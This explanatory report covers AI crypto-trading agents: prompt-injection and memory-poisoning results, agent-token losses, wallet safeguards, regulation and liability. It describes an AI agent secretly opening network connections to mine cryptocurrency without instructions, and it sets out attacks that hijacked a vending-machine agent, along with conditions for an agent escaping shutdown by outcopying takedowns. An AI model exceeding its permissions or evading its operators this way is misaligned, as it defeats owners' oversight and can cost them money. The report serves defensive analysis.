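The tests differ in difficulty and in the number of attempts, so these rates don't form a ranking. The rates for Opus 4.6 alone range from 0 to 78.6 percent.

A low success rate for one attempt can also be misleading. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of working, an attacker would have a 38 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 99 percent chance within 100. The measured rates were lower, so some targets must have resisted repeated attacks. But the measured rate of 63 percent is still far too high for a wallet that anyone can message for free, unlike Freysa, which charged for each attempt.

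Longer conversations can also help attackers. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 percent of the time with one message and 24.7 percent of the time over several messages. Cisco sells security products, and its test seems to have focused on users seeking forbidden content rather than strangers hijacking an agent.

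The results for Opus 4.8 show that safeguards around a model can now stop most prompt injections, at least in Anthropic's tests of its own browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results on every prompt-injection test it includes, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

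OpenAI has tried to improve its models by training an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against them. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that commonly used tests had become less informative because the company's latest models had already reached the top of them.

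GPT-Red attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new $100 item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order. A test on one machine can't establish a general success rate, but it shows what an attacker who has time to rehearse can do to an agent that handles sales.

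None of these results shows whether newer models have become equally good at resisting false memories. Research from 2026 still treats memory as a separate weakness. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection give incomplete protection. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs a single interaction to steer an agent's later responses and helps ensure that the agent retrieves the planted text. Its experiments used mostly synthetic data and harmless target outputs, so they don't measure how often such an attack could steal money.

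Patlan and colleagues' claim that memory needs its own protection has therefore held up, but they measured the 55.1 percent on a model from early 2025. They recommend that software check where each stored memory came from before an agent acts on it. The Discord message would then still have been marked as a stranger's when the user on X asked for a transfer. In a blog post about the study, Princeton AI Lab adds that a money transfer should never depend on memory alone.

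## Who made money and who lost it?

The thefts and mistakes described so far cost up to a few hundred thousand dollars each. People who traded agent tokens gained and lost far more, mostly without any attacker involved. Yu and colleagues measured these gains and losses for 11 projects on Solana, using blockchain records for 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens. Seven, including ai16z, used elizaOS, and the other four included Truth Terminal.

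### The peak and the collapse

Yu and colleagues list the peak market capitalisations of tokens for ten agents, seven built on elizaOS and three on Virtuals. Six of the tokens peaked between 2 and 14 January 2025. The ai16z token peaked on 9 January at $2.7 billion, more than 80 percent of the ten peaks combined.

Agent tokens then fell by an average of 93 percent from their peaks, with losses ranging from 88 to 99 percent. SOL fell 54 percent from its highest to its lowest point between October 2024 and November 2025. A $1,000 investment would have shrunk to $460 in SOL bought at the top and held to the bottom, and to about $70 if spread evenly across the agent tokens at their peaks. Few people bought only at the peak, so these percentages don't show what a typical buyer lost.

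Estimates of the market's size depend on which tokens researchers count. Xia and colleagues cite an estimate of $8.6 billion for blockchain-based agents in December 2024, just before the peak. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of $18.05 billion for 275 tokens in April 2025, after the crash. This total is higher because it includes infrastructure such as NEAR Protocol, a general-purpose blockchain.

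By 1 September 2026, those 275 tokens were worth $11.48 billion. The 80 that had stopped trading accounted for only $236 million of the decline, so most of the loss came from tokens that were still trading. Shen and colleagues also followed a smaller group of prominent projects. The median surviving project was worth 21.8 percent of its April 2025 value. In the category that includes trading agents, the median was 9 percent, though each category contained only a few projects. Anyone who bought in January 2025 had lost much of their money before these measurements began.

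### How to measure a wallet's gain or loss

A holder's gain or loss is realised on tokens they have sold and unrealised on tokens they still hold. If someone bought tokens at several prices and sold only some of them, calculating these amounts requires an assumption about which ones they sold. Yu and colleagues used first-in, first-out accounting, which assumes that people sell their oldest tokens first.

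Suppose someone buys 100 tokens at $1 each and later another 100 at $3. They sell 150 at $2 and keep 50, which are now worth $0.20 each.

- The first 100 tokens sold had cost $1 each, so they made $100.
- The other 50 sold had cost $3 each, so they lost $50. The realised gain is therefore $50.
- The 50 unsold tokens cost $150 and are worth $10, an unrealised loss of $140.

The person lost $90 in total, having spent $400, received $300 and kept tokens worth $10. A different rule would change the realised and unrealised parts but not the total.

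Yu and colleagues compared each wallet's balance at the end of each day with the previous day's, rather than using individual trades. They treated any increase as a purchase at that day's median price and any decrease as a sale.

This method makes it practical to cover almost a million wallets, but it gets some events wrong. If a project gives someone 1,000 tokens when the price is $1, and the price then falls to ten cents, the person is $100 better off, but the method records a loss of $900. It also records a sale when someone moves tokens to an exchange without selling them.

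The method can also miss trades opened and closed within a single day. A sniper who buys a new token at launch and sells it an hour later starts and ends the day with the same balance of that token, so the method records no profit. Yu and colleagues expect this to affect mainly high-frequency wallets, but those may include some of the biggest winners.

### A few large winners and many small losers

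At the end of February 2026, holders of the 11 tokens had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. Of the 925,323 wallets, 62.2 percent had lost money, 28 percent had gained and the rest had broken exactly even. The wallet count is the sum of each token's holders, so a wallet that held two of the tokens is counted twice.

The top 1 percent of winning wallets, 2,590 in total, made $1.81 billion, or 81.4 percent of all gains. That is an average of about $700,000 each. The largest single gain was $158.2 million, on ai16z.

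These figures imply that the winners gained about $2.2 billion in total and the losers lost about $2.4 billion. The $191.7 million is only the difference between the two. By this measure, other holders' gains matched most of the losses, as with the two traders on the bonding curve.

Yu and colleagues think early insiders and large investors took most of the profit. This is plausible, but the wallet data don't identify the wallets' owners. They also compare the pattern of gains to Ponzi and pyramid schemes, in which later participants' money pays earlier ones. They stress that they are only describing the pattern, because agent projects didn't necessarily promise fixed returns or plan to pay early buyers with later buyers' money.

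### How reliable is the $191.7 million?

The table below uses the paper's results for each project. Multiplying the average result by the number of wallets gives the combined result.

| Project | Wallets | Combined result | Median result | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$4.5 million | −$3.93 | $75.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | −$0.01 | $96.8 million |
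| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | −$0.19 | $43.9 million |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | −$23.7 million | −$1.85 | $1.2 million |
| Lola | 21,038 | −$3.0 million | $0.00 | $0.9 million |
| ICM | 20,745 | −$15.0 million | −$21.05 | $0.8 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$165.8 million | −$29.69 | $56.7 million |
| bAInance Labs | 6,920 | −$8.1 million | −$0.24 | $0.7 million |
| kotopia | 3,344 | −$0.1 million | $0.00 | $0.1 million |
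| TOPKEK | 2,051 | −$0.1 million | −$0.10 | $0.1 million |
| Nuclease DAO | 440 | −$4.0 million | −$10.07 | $3.2 million |

One small project, Aiccelerate DAO, had about 1 percent of the wallets but about 86 percent of the net loss. The other ten projects lost roughly $26 million in total, or $28 per wallet.

Aiccelerate's holders are unlikely to have lost $166 million in cash. Trades between holders cancel out, so someone outside the group would have had to receive the money. The project's treasury never held more than $172,000. Owners of liquidity pools or of wallets missing from the data might have received some of it, but $166 million would be a lot for a token whose whole supply was never worth more than $275 million.

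The way the method treats gifted tokens may be a better explanation. One Aiccelerate wallet shows a loss of $56.7 million. If it got all its tokens at once, it must have received at least a fifth of the supply, even if they were valued at the token's highest price. That looks more like a founder's allocation or a project's reserve than an ordinary purchase. If the owner got the tokens for free while the price was high, the method would still record a large loss.

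The same problem could affect the other projects. The four wallets with the largest individual losses at Truth Terminal, ai16z, Aiccelerate and Zerebro, one from each project, lost a total of $272.9 million, which is more than the net loss of all 925,323 wallets. Without those four, the holders as a group would show a profit of about $81 million. Some of the four could belong to exchanges, which hold tokens for many customers, and the paper describes no step for removing such wallets.

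The share of wallets that lost money is more reliable because no single wallet can change it much. But it measures wallets, not people, and it counts a wallet as losing money if it received free tokens that later fell in price.

Most of the losing wallets probably lost little. At eight of the 11 projects, the median result was zero or a loss of less than $4. (The paper states that median returns were negative on every platform, but its table gives zero for Lola and kotopia.) Since the average losing wallet lost about $4,200, a small number of very large losses must make up most of the total. The medians don't show how much each holder had invested, so a loss of $3.93 could be almost everything a person put in or a tiny part.

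Yu and colleagues give two figures for the holders' combined gains at the peak, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion. The first may cover only ai16z, since they put that project's peak gain at $2.45 billion. Holders could not have withdrawn either sum. The ai16z gain was close to the token's entire market capitalisation of $2.7 billion, as one would expect if most tokens were worth almost nothing when their holders first received them.

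The study also leaves out Virtuals agents, including AIXBT, and projects without a public treasury. It doesn't count the fees traders paid, because it values trades at the day's median price. The $191.7 million is therefore not an estimate of the public's total loss on agent tokens.

The researchers work at Pantera Capital and at Ava Labs, a blockchain company, and they interpret the results as signs of an immature market rather than a flawed business model. Their employers have an interest in that interpretation, although the figures make the projects look bad.

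### Why a treasury's gain need not reach token holders

While holders were down, the 11 treasuries were up $34.3 million in total. Yu and colleagues call these paper gains, but most of the ai16z treasury's large gain must have come from tokens it no longer owned. It held about $139,000 in November 2025, and the tokens it still had can't have gained more than they were worth.

Most of the gain must have come from tokens that had already left the wallet. The treasury may have sold them, but transfers to another wallet or distributions to members would also count as sales under this method. The fund was due to make a distribution to members in October 2025.

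Zerebro's treasury and token holders both made money, but Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its token holders gained as a group. Treasuries mostly owned other projects' tokens, so their results depended mainly on the prices of those tokens.

In many ordinary funds, investors can redeem their shares for a portion of the fund's assets. If the shares trade for much less than the assets are worth, someone can buy shares and redeem them at a profit, which pushes the share price back up. If token holders have no such right, the token's price can move independently of the treasury's value.

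Suppose a project has 100 million tokens priced at $1 each and a treasury of $1 million. Its agent doubles the treasury to $2 million by trading, but buyers lose interest and the token falls to ten cents. The agent has made a return of 100 percent, and someone who bought a token at $1 has lost 90 percent. Even if the project paid out its whole treasury to token holders, that person would get only two cents.

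Holders of ai16z had a right to a share of the assets when the fund closed. But the token's peak market capitalisation was about 118 times the treasury's peak value, so someone who paid a dollar at the token's peak got less than one cent's worth of assets. The agent would have had to grow the fund more than a hundredfold for its assets alone to justify that price.

Other agents had higher ratios of market capitalisation to assets. Aiccelerate's was about 1,600. Yu and colleagues write that the ratios for both Vader AI and Axelrod exceeded 10,000, but their table gives Vader AI a peak market capitalisation of $142,638,000 and peak assets of $27,470, a ratio of about 5,190. Axelrod's ratio was slightly above 10,000. At the low end, kotopia's token was worth about as much as its treasury.

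Each of these figures is a token's highest value divided by its treasury's highest value. Most treasuries peaked later than their tokens, so the ratio on the day a token peaked was usually higher.

Yu and colleagues compare these ratios with two other groups. Listed companies that hold cryptocurrency trade at one to three times the value of their assets. Established blockchain services, such as the lending platform Aave, have market capitalisations below the value of the funds deposited with them. The companies are the better comparison, because the money deposited in a lending service belongs to its customers, not its token holders.

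A high ratio doesn't prove that a token is overpriced, because an agent that sells advice may need few assets, as a consultancy does. But buyers then need a reason other than assets to expect an income, and most agent tokens gave them no claim to any income.

The treasuries' assets were also fragile. Every project's largest holdings included at least one token with a total value of less than $10 million. Some projects held other projects' tokens. Aiccelerate held bAInance's token, and bAInance Labs held kotopia's. The main holdings of ai16z included its own token. The treasuries were therefore likely to lose value along with the projects' tokens when interest in agents faded.

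### Could investors have shared the trading profits fairly?

Even if a project passed all its trading profits on to investors, other people might take some of the money first. Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The CoinAlg Bind* that a program that trades for a group of investors, which they call a collective investment algorithm or CoinAlg, must give up some profit to guarantee that insiders will treat investors fairly.

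If the strategy is secret, an insider who knows the next trade can exploit it. If the strategy is public, everyone can. One common method is a sandwich attack, in which somebody buys just before a large purchase and sells just after it. In the earlier pool, with 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000, and ignoring fees, an attack would go like this:

1. An agent is about to spend $10,000, which would normally buy about 90,900 tokens.
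2. The attacker spends $10,000 first and gets those 90,900 tokens. This raises the price.
3. The agent makes its purchase and gets only about 75,800 tokens. The price rises again.
4. The attacker sells for about $11,800 and makes $1,800 almost immediately.

Fábrega and colleagues define a strategy as private if the public can't fully predict its trades. They prove that an insider can gain an unfair advantage only if the strategy is private. This follows quite directly from the definitions, because an insider can't have an advantage if everyone else has the same information. But a strategy can be private without being unfair if the hidden information is useless for making money.

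An agent with a public strategy can partly defend itself against sandwich attacks by setting a price limit, so its purchase fails if someone has already pushed the price above that limit. In a single trade, this protects the agent at almost no cost.

When the agent trades repeatedly, an attacker can keep pushing the price just above the agent's limit, which blocks every purchase and costs the agent all its profit. The agent may then do better by accepting a looser limit and letting the attacker take a share each time. Blocking trades costs the attacker money too, so the threat works only if the agent believes the attacker will carry it out. The proof has the attacker commit to this in advance, for instance through a smart contract, and uses a simplified game rather than a full model of a market.

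The researchers then ran simulations with real prices and Uniswap pools from June 2024 to July 2025. They gave an imaginary agent perfect knowledge of future prices so that its trades would be profitable without interference. In one example, sandwich attacks reduced a public strategy's profit by 27.6 percent. A rival that copied each trade one block earlier captured nearly all the profit the agent would otherwise have made.

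In another run, the agent's strategy was private, but an insider learned about two minutes in advance whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale. This information alone reduced the profit by 17.8 percent.

These percentages don't predict results for real agents, which can't see the future and often have no trading profit to lose. Attacks were unprofitable when the agent's trades were small compared with the pool, because the attacker's fees exceeded the gain. Agents that bought obscure memecoins would have been more exposed, since the pools for those coins hold little money.

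All seven of the crypto agent projects that Fábrega and colleagues list, including ai16z, AIXBT and Truth Terminal, kept their strategies private. Investors therefore had to trust insiders, but the paper gives no evidence that any insider exploited them. The list gives AIXBT's peak assets as $755.4 million, almost exactly the peak market capitalisation reported for its token, so the researchers may have confused the two.

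Ordinary investment firms also keep their strategies secret. Allen and colleagues write that these firms can do so because regulation discourages insiders from taking advantage of clients. Crypto projects often operate outside those rules.

The CoinAlg theorems are about people who exploit an agent's trades. They don't cover platform fees or explain why someone would pay a dollar for one cent's worth of assets. Yu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because platforms earn fees whether or not users make money, the high ratios of market capitalisation to assets reflect the CoinAlg result. The two papers also don't independently confirm each other, since Yu and Zhao worked on both.

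### Were agent tokens worse than other memecoins?

Agent tokens appeared during a much larger boom in memecoins. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) reports that pump.fun, where GOAT began, accounted for 71 percent of new Solana tokens at its peak in the last quarter of 2024. Many agent tokens used the same kinds of launch sites and liquidity pools as coins named after dogs and cats.

In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, Mongardini and Mei (2025) studied meme coins on four blockchains. Of the 20,327 coins with price-change data from mid-October 2024 to mid-January 2025, about a third fell, a third rose and a third did not trade. They found at least one sign of manipulation in 584 (82.6 percent) of the 707 coins that had more than doubled.

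The most common sign was concentrated ownership. In 359 of the coins, the ten largest holders controlled more than 30 percent of the supply. Such concentration makes manipulation easier but doesn't show that it happened.

Evidence from actual trades was less common. The researchers found wash trading, where the same people repeatedly buy and sell a coin to make it look popular, in 282 coins. They looked for days when trading volume jumped more than sixfold while the price barely moved, then checked whether individual wallets had bought and sold nearly equal amounts. About half of these episodes involved only one wallet.

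For 40 coins, including some of those with wash trading, someone raised the price with a few small purchases in a nearly empty pool. If a pool contains only $50 in stablecoins, spending another $50 on the coin quadruples its price and therefore its market capitalisation. The median cost of doing this was $54.

Eleven coins showed both patterns, so 311 of the 707, or 44 percent, had evidence of wash trading or an artificial price rise. This is a better estimate of the share that were manipulated than 82.6 percent, although the researchers' strict tests may have missed some cases. Unsuccessful coins showed the patterns too. Of 124 coins that the price-tracking sites CoinMarketCap and CoinGecko had removed, 68 percent showed at least one.

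The two studies can't settle whether agent tokens were worse investments, because Mongardini and Mei measured coins while Yu and colleagues measured wallets. Most of the memecoin data also end in mid-January 2025, near the peak for agent tokens and before the collapse that caused most holders' losses. The memecoin sample probably includes some agent tokens, since about 5 percent of the established coins had "AI" in their names, but the researchers don't report separate results for them.

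A fair comparison would match agent tokens with ordinary memecoins launched on the same sites in the same weeks, then calculate holders' gains and losses the same way for both groups. If holders in both groups had similar losses, the AI label would have made little difference to the outcome.

### How much of the loss had anything to do with AI?

Bad trading by the agents cannot explain the collapse in token prices. At its peak, the ai16z treasury held about $23 million, less than 1 percent of the token's market capitalisation, so losing all of it would have justified a fall of less than 1 percent in the token's price. Instead, the treasury recorded a gain while the token collapsed.

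A general fall in crypto prices explains part of the loss. For every $100 invested at the peak, a holder of SOL lost up to $54 and an average holder of agent tokens lost about $93. Someone who bought agent tokens instead of SOL therefore lost roughly $39 more.

AI, the usual risks of small and heavily promoted tokens, or both could explain that extra loss. Yu and colleagues found that memecoins and other AI tokens fell over the same period. They also found that agents' tokens peaked at around the same time regardless of what each project was doing, which suggests that shared enthusiasm drove prices more than news about particular agents.

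People bought these tokens partly because the idea of an autonomous AI appealed to them. GOAT fell sharply when followers began to suspect that a human wrote Truth Terminal's posts, so that appeal could fade even if no agent made a bad trade.

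## Who could have prevented the losses, and how?

Agents' owners lost money to thefts and mistakes, while most people who lost money on agent tokens lost it by trading. Different people could have prevented each kind of loss. Marino and Juels argue, however, that cryptocurrency makes AI agents dangerous in ways that bank accounts don't, which would limit what even a careful operator or platform could do.

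### Does a blockchain create new kinds of harm?

Marino and Juels start from four properties of blockchains. No bank or government can block a payment, nobody can undo one, addresses don't carry names, and smart contracts let strangers trade without trusting each other. Agents are cheap to copy, make mistakes and may seek money as a step toward some other goal. Marino and Juels think this combination produces three new kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

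The main example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its holdings however it likes. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Autonomy means nobody can remove the contract, so it may keep taking people's money even after someone shuts down the agent. Anonymity means investigators may not be able to find out which agent wrote it, or whether an agent was involved at all. Automaticity means the agent can recruit helpers by promising them payment through another smart contract, for instance as a bounty for a crime. The helpers don't have to trust the agent, because the contract pays them once it confirms they have done the job.

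The claim about autonomy is only partly right. Nobody can switch off a wallet, but the agent that uses it has to run on a computer, and the computer's owner can usually switch that off. Qu and colleagues describe what an agent would need to escape this control. It would have to buy computing power, copy itself to new machines and start copies faster than people removed them:

*λ*(spawn) > *λ*(takedown)

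An agent that started three copies a day would spread if hosting companies could remove only two a day, but it would soon disappear if they could remove five. None of the best-known crypto agents came close to spreading this way. Andy Ayrey could stop Truth Terminal, Nik Pash restarted Lobstar Wilde himself, and AIXBT's team paused its dashboard after the theft.

Some developers are trying to remove operators' control over their agents. Marino and Juels point to a partnership between elizaOS and the blockchain network Oasis that lets people run agents inside protected processors spread across the network. This protection keeps an operator from tampering with an agent's trades, but it also makes it harder for anyone to step in when the agent goes wrong.

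Anonymity has been more of a problem with people than with agents. Nobody has publicly identified the person who created GOAT or the one who robbed AIXBT, but the public knew which agents were involved. Marino and Juels are more convincing when they say that anonymity makes agents hard to count and study, since the blockchain doesn't show whether software or a person started a payment.

A smart contract can pay a bounty automatically only if it can check that the job was done. Code can test whether a stolen password is correct, but many jobs need a judge, as the illustration sold through escrow did. None of the well-known losses involved a bounty of this kind.

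Marino and Juels accept that their premises have gaps. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can sometimes block funds, and transactions on Ethereum have been rolled back at least once. But they argue that an agent could learn to use mixers or exchanges with lax rules. Freezing also wouldn't have helped much in the known cases, because AIXBT lost ether and Grok's wallet lost a memecoin, and neither has an issuer that can freeze it.

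Critics could also say that these are familiar blockchain crimes, now committed by agents. Marino and Juels answer that agents add scale, error and goals of their own. In the case of Lobstar Wilde's gift, a person who typed the wrong amount would also have been unable to get the tokens back. The agent did make a difference, because nobody looked at the amount first, but the owner could have removed that difference by setting a limit in the wallet's software.

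### Limits in the wallet

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes software that sits between an agent and its private key and applies eight checks to every payment. If a payment fails any of them, the software sends it to the owner's phone or browser for approval. Each check has a cost for an agent that trades:

| Check | What it catches | Cost to a trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per transaction | One very large payment | The agent must split large trades and pay network fees on each part |
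| Budget limit | Many small payments that add up | The agent may have to stop on a busy day |
| Approved addresses | Payments to strangers | The owner must add every new exchange or supplier |
| First-payment review | The first payment to a new recipient | The agent waits for a person |
| Approved methods | Uses of a smart contract that the agent doesn't need | The owner must set up each new service |
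| Approved blockchains | Payments on unexpected networks | The agent misses trades elsewhere |
| Time window | Payments outside set hours | Crypto markets never close |
| Minimum balance | Payments that would nearly empty the wallet | Some of the money sits idle |

The checks work better together. With only a $1,000 limit per transaction, someone who controlled AIXBT's dashboard could still have taken $104,000 by queuing 104 payments. Adding a daily budget of $5,000 would have stopped the thief after five payments.

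A thief can still take money from an agent that can only pay approved addresses. Suppose the list contains only a decentralised exchange, so the agent can't send money directly to the thief. The thief can create a worthless token, put some of it in a pool on that exchange and persuade the agent to buy it. The payment goes to an approved address, and the thief collects the money from the pool. To prevent this, the owner would also have to restrict which tokens the agent can buy, but an agent looking for new memecoins could hardly work under that rule.

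Wang's design depends on the agent having no other way to reach the key. The software that signs payments must run separately from the agent, and the agent must not be able to change the limits or reset the record of what it has spent. The signing software must also check each transaction itself, not just the agent's description of it. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could describe a payment as $5 to a supplier and submit a transaction that sends $5,000 to a thief. The usual elizaOS setup doesn't meet the requirement for separation, because the agent's program holds the key. A limit written into that program would still stop a tricked model, but not a malicious plugin running alongside the model.

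Wang aims to block at least 90 percent of unauthorised payments while stopping or delaying no more than 5 percent of legitimate ones, with a typical delay of under a fifth of a second. These figures are hypotheses that Wang proposes to test.

A delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters to an agent that makes a decision every five minutes, but waiting for a person matters much more. The agents that traded memecoins in early 2026 each carried out roughly four blockchain actions a day. An owner could approve that many, but if the agent traded around the clock and the owner slept for eight hours, about a third of the requests would arrive during the night. If an agent made 300 payments a day, even software that met Wang's target and referred only 5 percent of them would send the owner 15 requests a day, and the owner might begin approving them without reading them. Marino and Juels also want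 researchers to study how an agent might deceive people into approving payments.

Another option is to hold each payment for a while so the owner can cancel it. The agents that traded perpetual futures in 2026 typically kept a position for about two hours, so a one-hour delay would make many of their decisions outdated. If the delay took place on the blockchain, other traders could see the pending purchase and buy first.

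A trading agent has to swap tokens quickly but rarely needs to send money to someone new. Its owner could let it trade on approved exchanges without delay, but require approval or a day's wait for any withdrawal to a new address. This would have stopped both payments from AIXBT's wallet without slowing any trades.

Developers can already get some of these controls. human.tech's *ElizaOS*, a guide from a wallet provider, describes a plugin that lets an elizaOS agent spend freely up to a limit. Above that limit, the agent has to wait for the owner to approve the payment on Telegram. Because the approval comes through a separate app, the agent's false memory that the owner has already agreed shouldn't be enough to release the money. A thief could still take amounts below the limit. The plugin works, according to the guide, but the elizaOS project had not yet added it to the official list, so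 developers had to find it themselves.

Marino and Juels also suggest wallets that need several people's signatures, reversible transactions and kill switches for smart contracts. To make these controls acceptable to other blockchain users, they want to apply them only to agents. But they say it is hard to tell an agent's address from a person's, so the controls would mostly cover agents whose operators volunteered. That would help owners protect their own money but do little to stop an operator who wanted to cheat other people.

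### What frameworks and launch platforms could require

The easiest change for a framework is to make limits the default. The elizaOS documentation recommended spending limits but left developers to add them. The project could instead have shipped the wallet plugin with a limit of, say, $100 a day and set to take orders only from the owner. Developers could have raised the limit by changing one setting. Some would have done so carelessly, but nobody would have given a stranger access to a full wallet by forgetting a step.

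Such defaults wouldn't have helped people who bought agent tokens. These buyers needed to know what they were buying, and launch platforms could have required creators to disclose who can use the agent's private key, whether a person approves its trades, which wallet it uses, how much of the token insiders own, and what the token entitles its holder to. Yu and colleagues had to interview developers to learn that most agents on Virtuals were simple, which buyers had no opportunity to do.

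A creator could lie on the form. Proofs from protected hardware would help check the claims about software, and buyers could at least use a false written statement as evidence in court.

Platforms could also have refused to list a token until its creator showed them a working agent. An employee would have had to check this, because a smart contract can't. Virtuals' launchpad had about 48 launches a day in its first three weeks, which three full-time reviewers could have handled if each check took half an hour. At $150 per launch, creators were paying about $7,000 a day, so the cost of reviewers doesn't seem prohibitive.

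The platforms had little reason to require that agents work. Virtuals collected trading fees whether or not an agent worked, and a creator it turned away could go to pump.fun, which didn't require an agent at all. A working agent also didn't guarantee a good investment, since the ai16z team built real software and its token still collapsed.

### What US regulators and courts did

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares, in the United States. Companies that sell securities to the public generally have to register the sale and publish information about their finances and risks. On 27 February 2025, about seven weeks after agent tokens peaked, SEC staff concluded in their *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* that typical memecoins are not securities, which means that federal securities law doesn't protect their buyers.

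The officials applied the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case. Under it, a deal is a security if people invest in an enterprise and reasonably expect profits from other people's work. The officials said memecoins fail the test because promoters don't pool buyers' money to develop a business, and buyers hope to profit from speculation rather than from anyone's management. Promoting a coin on social media and getting it listed on exchanges probably don't count as management.

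GOAT fits this description well because its creator promised no business, its holders had no claim on anything, and Truth Terminal contributed publicity. The ai16z token fits poorly because contributors had pooled their money in a fund, and the project advertised that an AI manager built by its developers would invest it. The officials excluded products that are meme coins in name only, so an investment fund couldn't escape the law by calling its token a meme coin. However, they did not discuss AI agents, and their statement has no legal force.

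The SEC's commissioners adopted their own position on 17 March 2026, in SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). (The CFTC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates futures markets.) They classed memecoins as digital collectibles, along with artwork and trading cards, and said that these are not securities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Issues Interpretation Applying Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets* (2026). The SEC will follow the interpretation when it decides whom to sue, but Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) warns that courts don't have to follow it and that it doesn't settle how state securities laws apply.

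An agent token that is not itself a security can still be part of an investment contract if its seller promises to work for the buyers' profit. The law firm Davis Polk considers it unclear when such a contract begins to cover a token and for how long. Suppose a team sells a token by promising an AI fund manager, then gives up on the manager a year later. Someone who then buys the token on an exchange may or may not have the same protection as the first buyers.

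In April 2026, buyers of ai16z filed a class action in a federal court in New York against Shaw Walters, Eliza Labs and others. They accused the defendants of presenting the project as a fund run by an independent AI when Walters and other insiders controlled it. Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* lists six claims, including deceptive business practices, false advertising and negligent misrepresentation. None of them is a securities claim, so the buyers didn't need to prove that the token was a security.

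The plaintiffs also objected to the replacement of ai16z with the elizaOS token. According to the complaint, the total supply grew from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion, but existing holders received only 60 percent of the new supply. Someone who held 11 million tokens, or 1 percent of the old supply, would have received 66 million, or 0.6 percent of the new supply. The plaintiffs allege that the remaining 40 percent went to insiders, including private investors whom the project didn't name.

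The case ended before a court ruled on the allegations. In August 2026, Walters announced that the project had settled by handing over its remaining treasury and other available funds. He called the claim "ridiculous" but said the team couldn't afford to fight it, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). He also said the token was dead and he would never launch another linked to Eliza.

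The lawsuit shows that buyers could find the people behind an "autonomous" fund and make them pay, contrary to Marino and Juels's fear that victims will have nobody to pursue. But little money was left to collect. The complaint identified at least 3,945 wallets that had lost money. Split evenly among them, the wallet that Yu and colleagues valued at about $139,000 in November 2025 would have provided about $35 each, before legal fees. The settlement may have included more than that, but buyers had paid most of their money to earlier holders, not to the fund.

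The SEC has meanwhile pursued people it accuses of making up AI traders. The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes two cases from September 2026. One defendant, Cryptoaiml, allegedly claimed 98 percent accuracy for its AI trading signals but made no trades. Another, TSAI Pro, allegedly rented out trading bots that did not exist. A third case, from August, concerned a marketplace for AI models. None of the three cases involved an agent token.

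It is easier to prove that a bot doesn't exist than to prove that a real one was less independent than its promoters claimed. In a case about the ai16z agent, a court would have had to decide how much a person can do for an agent before it is false to call it "autonomous".

Earlier enforcement might have discouraged some false advertising. It is less clear that disclosure would have prevented the collapse, because people kept buying ai16z tokens after journalists had reported that the fund owned about one cent of assets for every dollar of tokens.

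### Who is liable for an agent's payment?

The law doesn't treat an AI program as a person, so nobody can sue it. Qu and colleagues explain that courts look instead to whoever developed, deployed or operated it. They cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge let a product liability suit go ahead against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

Responsibility for a loss is easy to assign when one person builds, funds and runs the agent. Pash did all three for Lobstar Wilde, so he was responsible for its loss. Responsibility for the theft from Grok's wallet is harder to assign, because the attacker, Bankr's software and xAI's model each played a part. The attacker returned most of the money, so whether either company would have owed anything was never settled.

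A lawsuit outside crypto may give developers a better idea of their legal liability. Jones (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents and Hugging Face Hack* that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged failures behind an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI both developed and ran those agents, so a ruling against it might do little to clarify the liability of a developer whose model a stranger has connected to a wallet.

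Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal identity, like that of a company. A court could then fine an agent or freeze its funds, and the law could require it to carry insurance. But people might use agents to avoid responsibility, for example by letting an agent with an empty wallet take the blame for a fraud. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts seize an agent's assets while keeping the people who enabled it or profited from it liable. They admit that none of this would deter someone who releases an agent anonymously.

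### What model developers test for

Marino and Juels want AI companies to treat the ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, a term for skills that could let a model cause great harm. An agent that can acquire money can buy the computing power it would need to copy itself. They note that some tests for self-replication already check whether a model can set up a bitcoin wallet. They would also test whether agents create fraudulent contracts or hide their payments, and would run these tests even on agents that nobody has given a wallet. Researchers at Alibaba, for example, found that one of their agents had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without instructions. A wallet provider's spending limits can't control a wallet that an agent sets up itself.

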